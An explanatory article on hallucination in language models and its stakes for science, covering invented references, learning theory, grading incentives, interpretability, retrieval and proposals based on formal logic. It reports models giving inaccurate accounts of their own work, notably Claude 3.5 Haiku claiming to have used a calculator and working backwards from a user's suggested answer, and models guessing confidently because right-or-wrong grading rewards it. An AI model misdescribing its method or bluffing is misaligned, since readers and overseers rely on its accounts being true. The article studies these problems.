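# AI hallucination as a problem of truth for science, and proposals to fix it with formal logic

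## What do hallucination, truth, validity and proof mean here?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement from a generative model, a program that produces text, images or other material resembling the examples it learned from. Large language models, the generative models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text, and their hallucinations now appear in published scientific papers. Some researchers propose accepting a model's output only if a logical system can check it. Judging those proposals requires some terms from both logic and machine learning.

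A good example is a reference that an AI system generated during a study in 2025. It cites a 2022 review article by J. L. Schleider, M. R. Abel and J. R. Weisz, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", in volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. No such article exists. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) examines each part of the reference. Schleider has published research on single-session interventions for teenagers, and the co-authors have published with Schleider. Their real titles share words with the invented one. The volume number fits the year, and the page range fits the volume. The DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give an article, begins like that journal's DOIs but leads to no publication.

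*GhostCite* (2026), a study of citation validity, observes that references are easy to counterfeit because they follow rigid templates. A working DOI does not prove that a reference is genuine. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's model GPT-4o write literature reviews on mental disorders, then tried to trace every reference. Of the 33 DOIs that came with invented references, 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects. The team counted a reference as genuine if a real publication closely matched both its title and its authors, even if the volume or DOI was wrong. They counted it as invented only if they found nothing after searching several databases and the journal issue itself.

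Some cases are close to that border. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who works on detecting fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and the DOI did not lead to the preprint. *Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices* (Duane, Ashley and Larkin, 2026), the paper that cited him, itself warns readers about "hallucinated references". Brett Duane told Naddaf and Quill that the error began with a language model's suggestion and did not affect the paper's conclusions. The journal corrected the error in March 2026. If Duane is right, it did little damage. The philosopher Charles Rathkopf reserves the term "corrosive hallucination" for a worse kind of error, one that is substantively misleading and that researchers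 cannot systematically anticipate.

### How a language model learns

A language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment at each point. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text provides only examples of fluent language, without labels marking statements as true or false. In post-training, developers adjust the model again using feedback on whole answers, either from people who compare answers and pick the better one or from another program that scores them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which post-training reduced hallucinations, including the repetition of conspiracy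 theories.

Pretraining compares a sentence with other text, and post-training compares it with a grader's verdict, so neither stage compares it with the world. When the grader has looked up the answer, the verdict brings truth into training, but directly only for the questions that were graded. A chatbot with a search engine can fetch real pages, which become part of the text that the model continues, but the model still produces each new sentence by prediction.

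For the same reason, a chatbot may be unreliable for checking references. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) describes a pharmaceutical sciences journal article that criticized websites where readers review papers after publication. Five of the article's 17 references did not appear to exist, including one that credited a cofounder of Retraction Watch with a *Nature* article he never wrote. The article's last author, Mohammad Abdollahi, said that two co-authors had caused the problem by using ChatGPT to make sure the references contained no mistakes.

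### Errors against a source and errors against the world

Suppose a program turns a database entry into a sentence, and the entry lists a restaurant as Italian and cheap. A sentence describing a cheap Norwegian restaurant contradicts the entry, while one describing a cheap vegetarian Italian restaurant adds something that the entry neither supports nor rules out. van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, uses such examples to compare rival definitions. One widely used survey calls the contradiction an "intrinsic" hallucination and the unsupported addition an "extrinsic" one. The addition might well be true, since the restaurant may serve no meat.

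Kalai and colleagues divide hallucinations differently. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt, as when a chatbot miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or external reality. The two uses of "extrinsic" are easy to confuse, but a statement that is merely unsupported can still be true, unlike one that contradicts reality.

Most questions people ask a chatbot come with no source to check the answer against. Van Deemter notes that for open-ended questions and essays, it is hard to say what input the text is supposed to express, so an evaluator has to ask whether the text is true. Truth is much harder to test than agreement with a database entry.

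Other errors come from the training text. A model that has learned the text well will repeat misconceptions that are common in it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* separates these inherited errors from arbitrary ones, where the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When asked several times for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Asking again can expose an arbitrary error like this, but not a misconception that the model repeats every time.

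Whether a falsehood learned from the training data counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Some researchers define hallucination as output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt, which would exclude it. Kalai and colleagues avoid choosing between definitions by assuming, for their mathematics, that the training data contain no errors, so any factual error is also ungrounded. Real training data do contain errors. Under the definition given at the start, a plausible falsehood is a hallucination regardless of its source.

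Abstention and calibration describe how a system handles its own uncertainty. Abstention is answering "I don't know" or refusing to certify a claim. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct and about 20% are still wrong.

### The dispute over the word

Psychiatrists use "hallucination" for a sensory experience without an external stimulus, but language models have no sensory experiences. Smith, Greaves and Panch argue in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023) that "confabulation" is the better term, because it means producing incorrect details without recognising them as incorrect and does not imply perception. Even this term fits only loosely. According to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, language models behave like people who confabulate, in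 that both fill gaps with something coherent, but the mechanisms differ because a language model has no episodic memory in which a gap could open. The study of semantic entropy also uses "confabulation", but only for wrong answers that are also arbitrary.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed the term "bullshit" for chatbot output in 2024, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Unlike a bullshitter, a liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. They are confident that chatbot output is at least "soft" bullshit, which requires no intention to deceive. They object to both "hallucination" and "confabulation" because each suggests that something exceptional happens when the output is false, although the same process produces both true and false sentences.

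Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words as metaphors from human mental life that do not help anyone understand factual errors. "Hallucination" nevertheless remains the usual word in technical papers and in the press. "Indifference" seems a little strong for a system whose developers reward correct answers in post-training. But the observation about process holds whatever the errors are called. If the same procedure produces true and false sentences, readers cannot tell them apart by their fluency, and a check has to rely on something else.

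### Truth, consistency and validity

A statement is true if it agrees with how things are. The Schleider reference implies that a certain article exists. No such article exists, so the reference is false, however well formed it may be.

A set of statements is consistent if all of them could be true together. Consistency is weaker than truth, since a page of invented findings can be consistent. An inconsistent set must contain at least one false statement, though logic alone can seldom show which statements are false.

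Validity belongs to arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Consider this one:

> Penicillin kills all bacteria.
> *Mycoplasma pneumoniae* is a bacterium.
> Therefore penicillin kills *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*.

The argument is valid, but its first premise and its conclusion are false. Penicillin works by disrupting the construction of the bacterial cell wall, and *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, a cause of pneumonia, has no cell wall. Checking the reasoning alone would not reveal the false premise.

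If we replace *Mycoplasma* with *Streptococcus pyogenes*, the cause of strep throat, the conclusion is true, although the first premise is still false. If we then weaken that premise to "Penicillin kills some bacteria", the premises and conclusion are all true, but the argument is invalid because the premises allow *Streptococcus pyogenes* to be one of the bacteria that penicillin doesn't kill.

A sound argument is a valid argument with true premises, so its conclusion is also true. Logicians also call a proof system sound if its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. Science needs sound arguments, but logic alone supplies only validity. The premise about penicillin has to come from laboratory work or a paper reporting it.

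Validity is also the basis of van Deemter's classification of errors in generated text. A summary that follows logically from its source adds nothing to it, but may still be false because the source may be false. Machine-learning papers sometimes use the word differently. In their mathematics, Kalai and colleagues call an output "valid" if it is not an error, which is closer to truth than to logical validity.

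### Proof and the programs that check it

A formal system consists of an exact language, some starting statements called axioms, and rules for deriving one statement from others. A statement is provable in the system if it can be derived from the axioms in a finite number of steps, each allowed by the rules. Provability is always relative to a system, and what we can learn about the world from a proof depends on whether the axioms and any further premises are true of the world.

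A proof assistant is a program in which people or AI systems write proofs in a formal language and a computer checks every step. Lean is a widely used one. In Lean the penicillin argument looks like this:

```
example (Organism : Type) (Bacterium Killed : Organism → Prop)
    (m : Organism)
    (h1 : ∀ x, Bacterium x → Killed x)
    (h2 : Bacterium m) : Killed m := h1 m h2
```

The line beginning `h1` contains the first premise: for every organism x, if x is a bacterium, then penicillin kills x. The second premise is `h2`, and the conclusion is `Killed m`. The proof is the expression at the end, `h1 m h2`, which applies the general premise to the organism m. Lean accepts this proof. Lean's kernel, a small core that users must trust, does the final check.

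A solver can check an argument without a written proof. It is a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") also handles arithmetic and data types. To test the penicillin argument, a user would enter the two premises and the denial of the conclusion. The solver would report that the three cannot all be true, which means the argument is valid. If the user then added the laboratory finding that penicillin does not kill *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, the solver would report that the finding and the two premises are inconsistent, but it could not determine which of them to reject.

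In the Lean version, `Killed` is only a label. Nothing in the program connects it with penicillin, and the proof would work just as well if the label were `Blue`. A proof can be flawless even when the translation is wrong, so somebody has to make sure that the specification, the formal statement of what is to be proved, means the same as the original sentence. Logicians and computer scientists call this property of a translation faithfulness. When an AI system translates ordinary-language statements or proofs into a formal language, it is called autoformalisation.

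Two theorems from the 1930s limit what formal systems can prove and what programs can decide in general. Under Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that has axioms a computer could list and is strong enough for basic arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical statements. The unsolvability of the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing, means that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. Checking a proof that is already written out in full is an easier task, because the proof is finite and each step can be tested mechanically.

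## Why do language models state falsehoods confidently?

Errors in the training text explain some hallucinations, but a language model trained on error-free text would still produce false statements. Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech published a proof of this in September 2025, under assumptions set out below. In their opening example, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although Kalai was born in the autumn.

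Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pretraining produces a model that guesses at facts it had no chance to learn, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper that *Nature* published in April 2026, kept the theorems and added experiments on newer models.

### From producing a statement to judging one

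A program would never state a falsehood if it always answered "I don't know" or only recited documents from an error-free training set. But it would be a poor model of language, because the goal of pretraining is to give every possible text roughly the probability with which it occurs. The proof therefore has to show that a model that comes close to this goal will make errors.

Kalai and colleagues do this by comparing writing with a yes-or-no test that they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If that probability is above a threshold, the model's verdict counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The error rates in the two tasks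 are related as follows:

```
err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ
```

- `err` is the probability that a text from the model is an error.
- `err_iiv` is the share of Is-It-Valid statements that the model misjudges.
- `|V|` and `|E|` are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among all plausible ones.
- `δ` is the difference between the model and the training distribution in how much total probability they give to the statements above the threshold.

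The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. A false statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, the model produces it at least twice as often as it appears there. The model also misjudges valid statements when it gives them low probabilities. Their share of the training text is twice their share of the test, and if δ is small, the model's low-probability statements must together make up about that same share of its output. Valid statements can contribute at most |V|/|E| to this total, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

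Suppose a model has no information about one person's birthday. One date is valid and 364 are errors. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. It is wrong about the true date, which makes up half the test, so `err_iiv` is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The actual rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

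The quantity δ measures a form of calibration so weak that even the model in this example, which has no information, satisfies it perfectly. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its training score, so training would not have settled there.

A model that makes no errors about unlearnable facts must therefore have a large δ. One example is a program that always answers "I don't know", since it puts all its probability on a sentence that is rare in human writing. Post-training can increase δ. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain.

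### Facts that appear only once

The general inequality does not identify which facts a model will get wrong, but an earlier theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives part of the answer. It concerns "arbitrary" facts, which no rule can predict. One of the paper's examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but if the same predictor composed whole sentences of this kind, nearly all would be false.

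They use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, and that I. J. Good published in 1953, to estimate how often a model will meet such a fact for the first time. If you remove one item at random from a collection, it will match none of the remaining items exactly when it appeared only once. The share of items that appear once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

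Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, `sr`. They count the questions that appear exactly once with an answer in the training data and divide by the number of training examples, N. Their theorem for arbitrary facts holds with a probability of at least 99%:

```
err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ
```

Here `min|E_c|` is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the theorem suggests that a base model, meaning one fresh from pretraining, will err on at least 20% of birthday facts, ignoring the correction terms. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, those terms lower the guaranteed minimum to 18.0%. With one million examples, it falls to 7.7%. Some calibrated algorithm provably does about as well as the singleton rate allows, with an error rate of at most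 20.1% given 100 million examples.

The singleton rate is the share of mentions, not of people, that involve someone mentioned only once. If a data set mentions one person's birthday eight times and two other people's once each, the rate is 2 in 10, although two of the three people are singletons. The theorem uses singletons to estimate how many questions will concern people absent from the model's training data. It does not imply that the model will be wrong about the people who appear there once.

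The result also assumes that the training data contain no errors, that there is only one way to write each fact, and that questions to the model follow the same distribution as questions in the training data. Each correct answer must also be random and independent of the others, so that one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where the data contain mistakes or the questions differ from those in training. Where facts follow a pattern, a model can learn the pattern and the bound no longer applies.

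*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on the same framework, points out a further limit of Kalai and Vempala's mathematics, which contains no semantic notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if the source of the training documents could have produced it. By that standard, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates exactly when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. This matters for science because the theorem concerns agreement with a source, and concerns truth only if the source is complete and correct.

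In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on models small enough to control. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often records repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, and miscalibration also rose, so a hallucination rate of 50% at the top end is compatible with the theorem.

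Miao and Kearns then trained four older language models on invented biographies. In the smallest, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training worsened calibration and cut hallucinations by about 40%, a trade-off that the theory permits. Late repetition made two GPT-2 models hallucinate more, although repeating examples early in training reduced their hallucinations by 8–10%. The numerical relationship varied so much between models that Miao and Kearns use the bound only as a guide to the direction of the effect. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal. The evidence supports a link between rare facts and hallucination, but the singleton rate of a chatbot's training data is not a reliable estimate of its error rate.

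### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training removes many errors, and it could teach a model to answer "I don't know" about every birthday it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to grading. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that is 50% likely to be right scores 0.5 on average, and even a birthday picked at random scores 1/365, while abstaining scores 0. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice, however uncertain the model is, and developers who select models by their scores will tend to select ones that guess.

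Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and didn't answer the remaining 63.2%, so o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone. When the researchers told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test had come from abstaining.

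They also surveyed ten benchmarks behind four prominent leaderboards, as of mid-2025. Nine of them marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (questions from dozens of academic fields). The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its rubric, a reply that does not help the user scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6, so WildBench too may favour guessing.

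The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in each question and instruct the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With this penalty, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). A guess that is 50% likely to be right then scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, and one that is 90% likely to be right scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6.

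| Confidence target | Penalty for an error | Average score, 50% guess | Average score, 90% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | 0 |

Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, for example in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want test designers to state the penalty in the questions of benchmarks that developers already compete on. They argue that a separate hallucination test would have little effect while all the other tests reward guessing.

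The *Nature* version reports a February 2026 test of stating the scoring in the question, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The test also used a simple safeguard, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini and from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested.

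In the same experiment, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard at penalties of 3 and 9, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. Stating the penalty for an error helps only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. The researchers also did not train any model under the new scoring, so they showed which methods a leaderboard would favour, but not how much hallucinations would fall. They acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

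We can show by arithmetic that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but it is harder to show that this grading is the main reason hallucinations persist. The evidence for that is circumstantial. Companies report these benchmarks when they release models, and presumably try to do well on them. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy.

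### What researchers have found inside models

A model that abstains needs an internal signal that separates what it has learned from what it has not. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a search for that signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The researchers looked for "features", patterns of internal activity they could match with a concept, and traced how one feature strengthens or weakens another.

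Researchers asked a language model which sport Michael Jordan plays, and asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. The model answered "Basketball" for Jordan and declined to answer for Batkin. It declines by default because any question from a user activates a group of "can't answer" features. Features for familiar people and topics suppress that group, and only Jordan's name activated them.

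To test whether the features caused the behaviour, the researchers changed them directly. They report in the full paper, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, that activating the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening those features in the Jordan question sometimes produced words of uncertainty, such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the changes had to be large compared with normal activity. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

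One of their cases resembles the invented references that reach scientific papers. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The model declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known author. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the familiarity features, and when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by him too. Recognising the name had apparently switched off the default refusal, although the model had no reliable answer.

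Ferrando and colleagues had already found similar features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and showed by intervention that these features affect its answers. They tested only English. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an online post, extends the work to Arabic, in which the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The intervention also worked on this false claim, which suggests that the features track familiarity and not truth.

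The signal also responds to things other than knowledge. In an August 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers found that asking the model to play a child strengthened an "I don't know" feature, even for a question the model normally answers correctly. A feature connected with problem difficulty also affected the signal. A model's "I don't know" is therefore useful evidence about the limits of its knowledge, but the absence of one is weak evidence that an answer is right.

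### Errors that the account explains less well

The statistical account works best for rare, arbitrary facts. Many birthdays and dates of death may appear only once in the training data, for example in an obituary. If so, their singleton rate is high, and the theorem predicts that a base model will make many errors about them. Most national capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem sets no useful minimum for errors about them. Models rarely get capitals wrong, which is compatible with the theorem but does not follow from it.

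The singleton theorem does not explain invented references well. A publication usually appears in many places, such as indexes, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so its singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala concluded that it is not statistically necessary for models to invent references. The *Nature* version suggests that models may invent them because neural networks store titles less reliably than a database does. This is possible, but it was suggested after the fact, and the singleton theorem would not have predicted the problem. The Karpathy experiment offers a more specific explanation, though it is based on one example in one model.

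Mistakes in counting and calculation have other causes. The general inequality also covers models that are badly suited to a task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the two before it. It cannot tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the word "She" or "He" is too far back, so it is wrong at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" partly because it receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter before answering and counted correctly. More training text is not the obvious fix for either failure.

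A language model can also give a false account of its own reasoning. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of 23,423, its response described using a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no trace of a calculation inside the model. When the user suggested an answer, the model worked backwards from it to produce the intermediate steps. A cosine follows from a rule, so singletons are irrelevant. The grading argument may explain why the model answered at all, but not why it gave a false description of its method. This kind of error is especially awkward in science, because readers rely on the description of a method to judge the result.

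Questions with false premises fall outside the singleton theorem too, because the theorem assumes that every question has a correct answer. Kalai and Vempala mention the prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which nobody could complete truthfully. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on a scientific version of this problem. The researchers made up 200 species names in the usual two-word Latin form, asked the models to classify them, and explicitly allowed "NA" for unknown species. The models classified the invented species in 33.6% of 11,399 replies.

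The rate ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the larger GPT-5 at 2.5%. Differences this large on the same questions suggest that a developer's choices matter a great deal, and GPT-5-nano's low rate indicates that a model doesn't have to be the largest to abstain.

The account is also less suited to long answers and tasks with many steps. Kalai and colleagues count a text as an error if it contains any falsehood, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as a wholly invented one. They acknowledge that degrees of hallucination would be more natural. Under their definition, length alone makes errors likely. If each statement had a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, a text of 100 statements would contain at least one falsehood about 63% of the time. In practice the errors are not independent. A wrong value in the second step of a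 calculation can make every later result false, even when each later step is valid.

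## Can hallucination be removed from the model itself?

Training has removed many of the factual errors that language models made a year ago. The testing company Artificial Analysis tracks these errors with AA-Omniscience, a set of hard questions from fields such as law, health, science and software. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a refusal neither gains nor loses points. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised version from October 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), with a score of 67.

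A model can raise this score by knowing more or by declining questions it would get wrong. We can separate the two by subtracting the net score from the accuracy, which gives the share of wrong answers. The remaining responses are refusals and partial answers. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 a net score of 20 on the original *AA-Omniscience* questions and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 43 on a later edition.

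| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Refused or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | original | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the share of wrong answers halved while the share of refusals stayed about the same, so the improvement seems to come from more correct answers rather than more refusals. The comparison probably understates the gain, because version 1.1 of the question set dropped questions that had become too easy. Models also did about as well on the company's private questions as on its public ones, so they had probably not just memorized the published answers.

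Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest, at 4%. The figures above put Fable 5.2's rate at about 57%, or 12 out of 21. But Gemini's net score was no higher than 64, so it got at most about two-thirds of the questions right and left roughly a third or more without a full answer. A very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have declined most of them.

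The trade-off also appears between models from the same company. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of refusals, and it can depend on details of the test. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, and that OpenAI changed it to 2% about three hours later. OpenAI also lowered the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate.

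### Retrieval and uncertainty estimates

Two common remedies add something to the model without using formal logic. The first, retrieval, uses a search program to find passages related to the question and put them into the prompt, so the model can draw on them as well as on its training. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, tested this on questions about US rivers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got 50.1% right from memory and 89.5% right with five retrieved passages per question. They ran each test only once, and on different numbers of questions, but a gap of 39 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

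Their retrieval system could not abstain, so the remaining 10.5% were presumably wrong answers. The search may return passages that are irrelevant or contradict each other, and the model may misread a good one. A retrieved paper may itself contain a false statement. Ackermann and Emanuilov cite a study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated in 17–33% of cases. A failed search is especially hard to interpret, because the fact may be false or just missing from the database.

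Uncertainty estimates, the other remedy, try to show which answers to distrust. The best-known method for language models is semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed further in 2024. They had a model answer the same question several times, grouped the answers by meaning, and calculated how widely they were spread:

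```
H = −Σ p_i ln p_i
```

Here `p_i` is the share of answers with meaning i. If all ten answers have the same meaning, H is zero. If six name one protein variant and four name another, H is about 0.67, a sign that the model may be guessing. But H is also zero when the model gives the same wrong answer ten times.

Later work simplified this check, as in the two-answer safeguard Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026. It also studied the limits of any such detector. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* proves that detecting hallucinations is equivalent to language identification, an older problem in which a learner sees correct sentences from an unknown language and has to work out which language it is. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that this is impossible for many collections of languages if the learner sees only correct examples, and that examples labelled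 as wrong make it much easier. A detector therefore needs information about which statements are false, and ordinary text doesn't label them.

Another approach looks at the network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Training produces one set of weights, although many slightly different sets would fit the data almost as well. If the network's prediction varies a lot across those sets, the data have not settled the answer. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, estimate this variation without exploring every weight. They vary the weights only along the few directions in which the training error changes most sharply. Along direction j, the variance is:

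```
σ_j² = 1 / (β λ_j + 1/σ_0²)
```

The curvature `λ_j` measures how sharply the error changes, `β` sets how much the data count, and `σ_0²` is the variance assumed before any data are used. The researchers draw random sets of weights from this distribution, run the network with each set, and record the spread of predictions. They add directions until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of the results held out from training.

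For a network of about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete, three directions were enough. Under the standard Bayesian choice of β, which grows with the amount of data, the intervals covered only about 60% of the results even with 50 directions. The researchers also varied the weights of a program that generates molecules and has about 1.6 million weights. With three directions, the number of valid molecules out of 10,000 fell from 8,692 to 4,435. This test measured only how sensitive the program was to changes in its weights, and the researchers had not expected it to improve the predictions.

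Highfield (2026) notes in *How Science Works* that nobody has yet shown that the method detects hallucinations in a chatbot. Edeling and Coveney leave its use on fine-tuned language models to future work. Even if the method works on those models, an uncertainty estimate only gives a user reason to be careful. It does not supply the right answer, and a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

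### The diagonal argument

Some researchers argue that no improvement to a model could ever remove all its hallucinations. The best-known proof comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. It has four premises:

1. A language model is a program that always finishes and gives an output for every input.
2. Every input has exactly one correct output, and some program could compute it. The function f gives these correct outputs.
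3. The model learns about f only from examples of inputs with their correct outputs.
4. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f for at least one input.

The proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal method. List all the models, at every stage of their training, and list all possible questions. Then define f so that it disagrees with the first model on the first question, with the second model on the second question, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, the table might look like this:

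| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer f | no | yes | no |

Each model is wrong at least once, however long the list is. If f has enough possible answers, we can make every model wrong about infinitely many questions by having f disagree with the first ten models on the tenth question, the first eleven on the eleventh, and so on.

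Xu and colleagues' mathematics is correct, but it proves less than their paper's title suggests. It shows that for any model, there is some possible set of correct answers that the model fails to match. The proof builds that set from the models' own answers, whereas the facts of chemistry don't depend on what any chatbot says. Xu and colleagues extend the result to actual chatbots by saying that their formal world is part of the real one, but this doesn't identify a real-world question that a given model will get wrong.

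They do give more concrete examples, based on computing time. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n made from two letters, over a million for n = 20, so a model whose running time grows only polynomially with n cannot list them all for every n. This is a real limit, but scientists seldom ask a chatbot for such a list and could write a short program instead.

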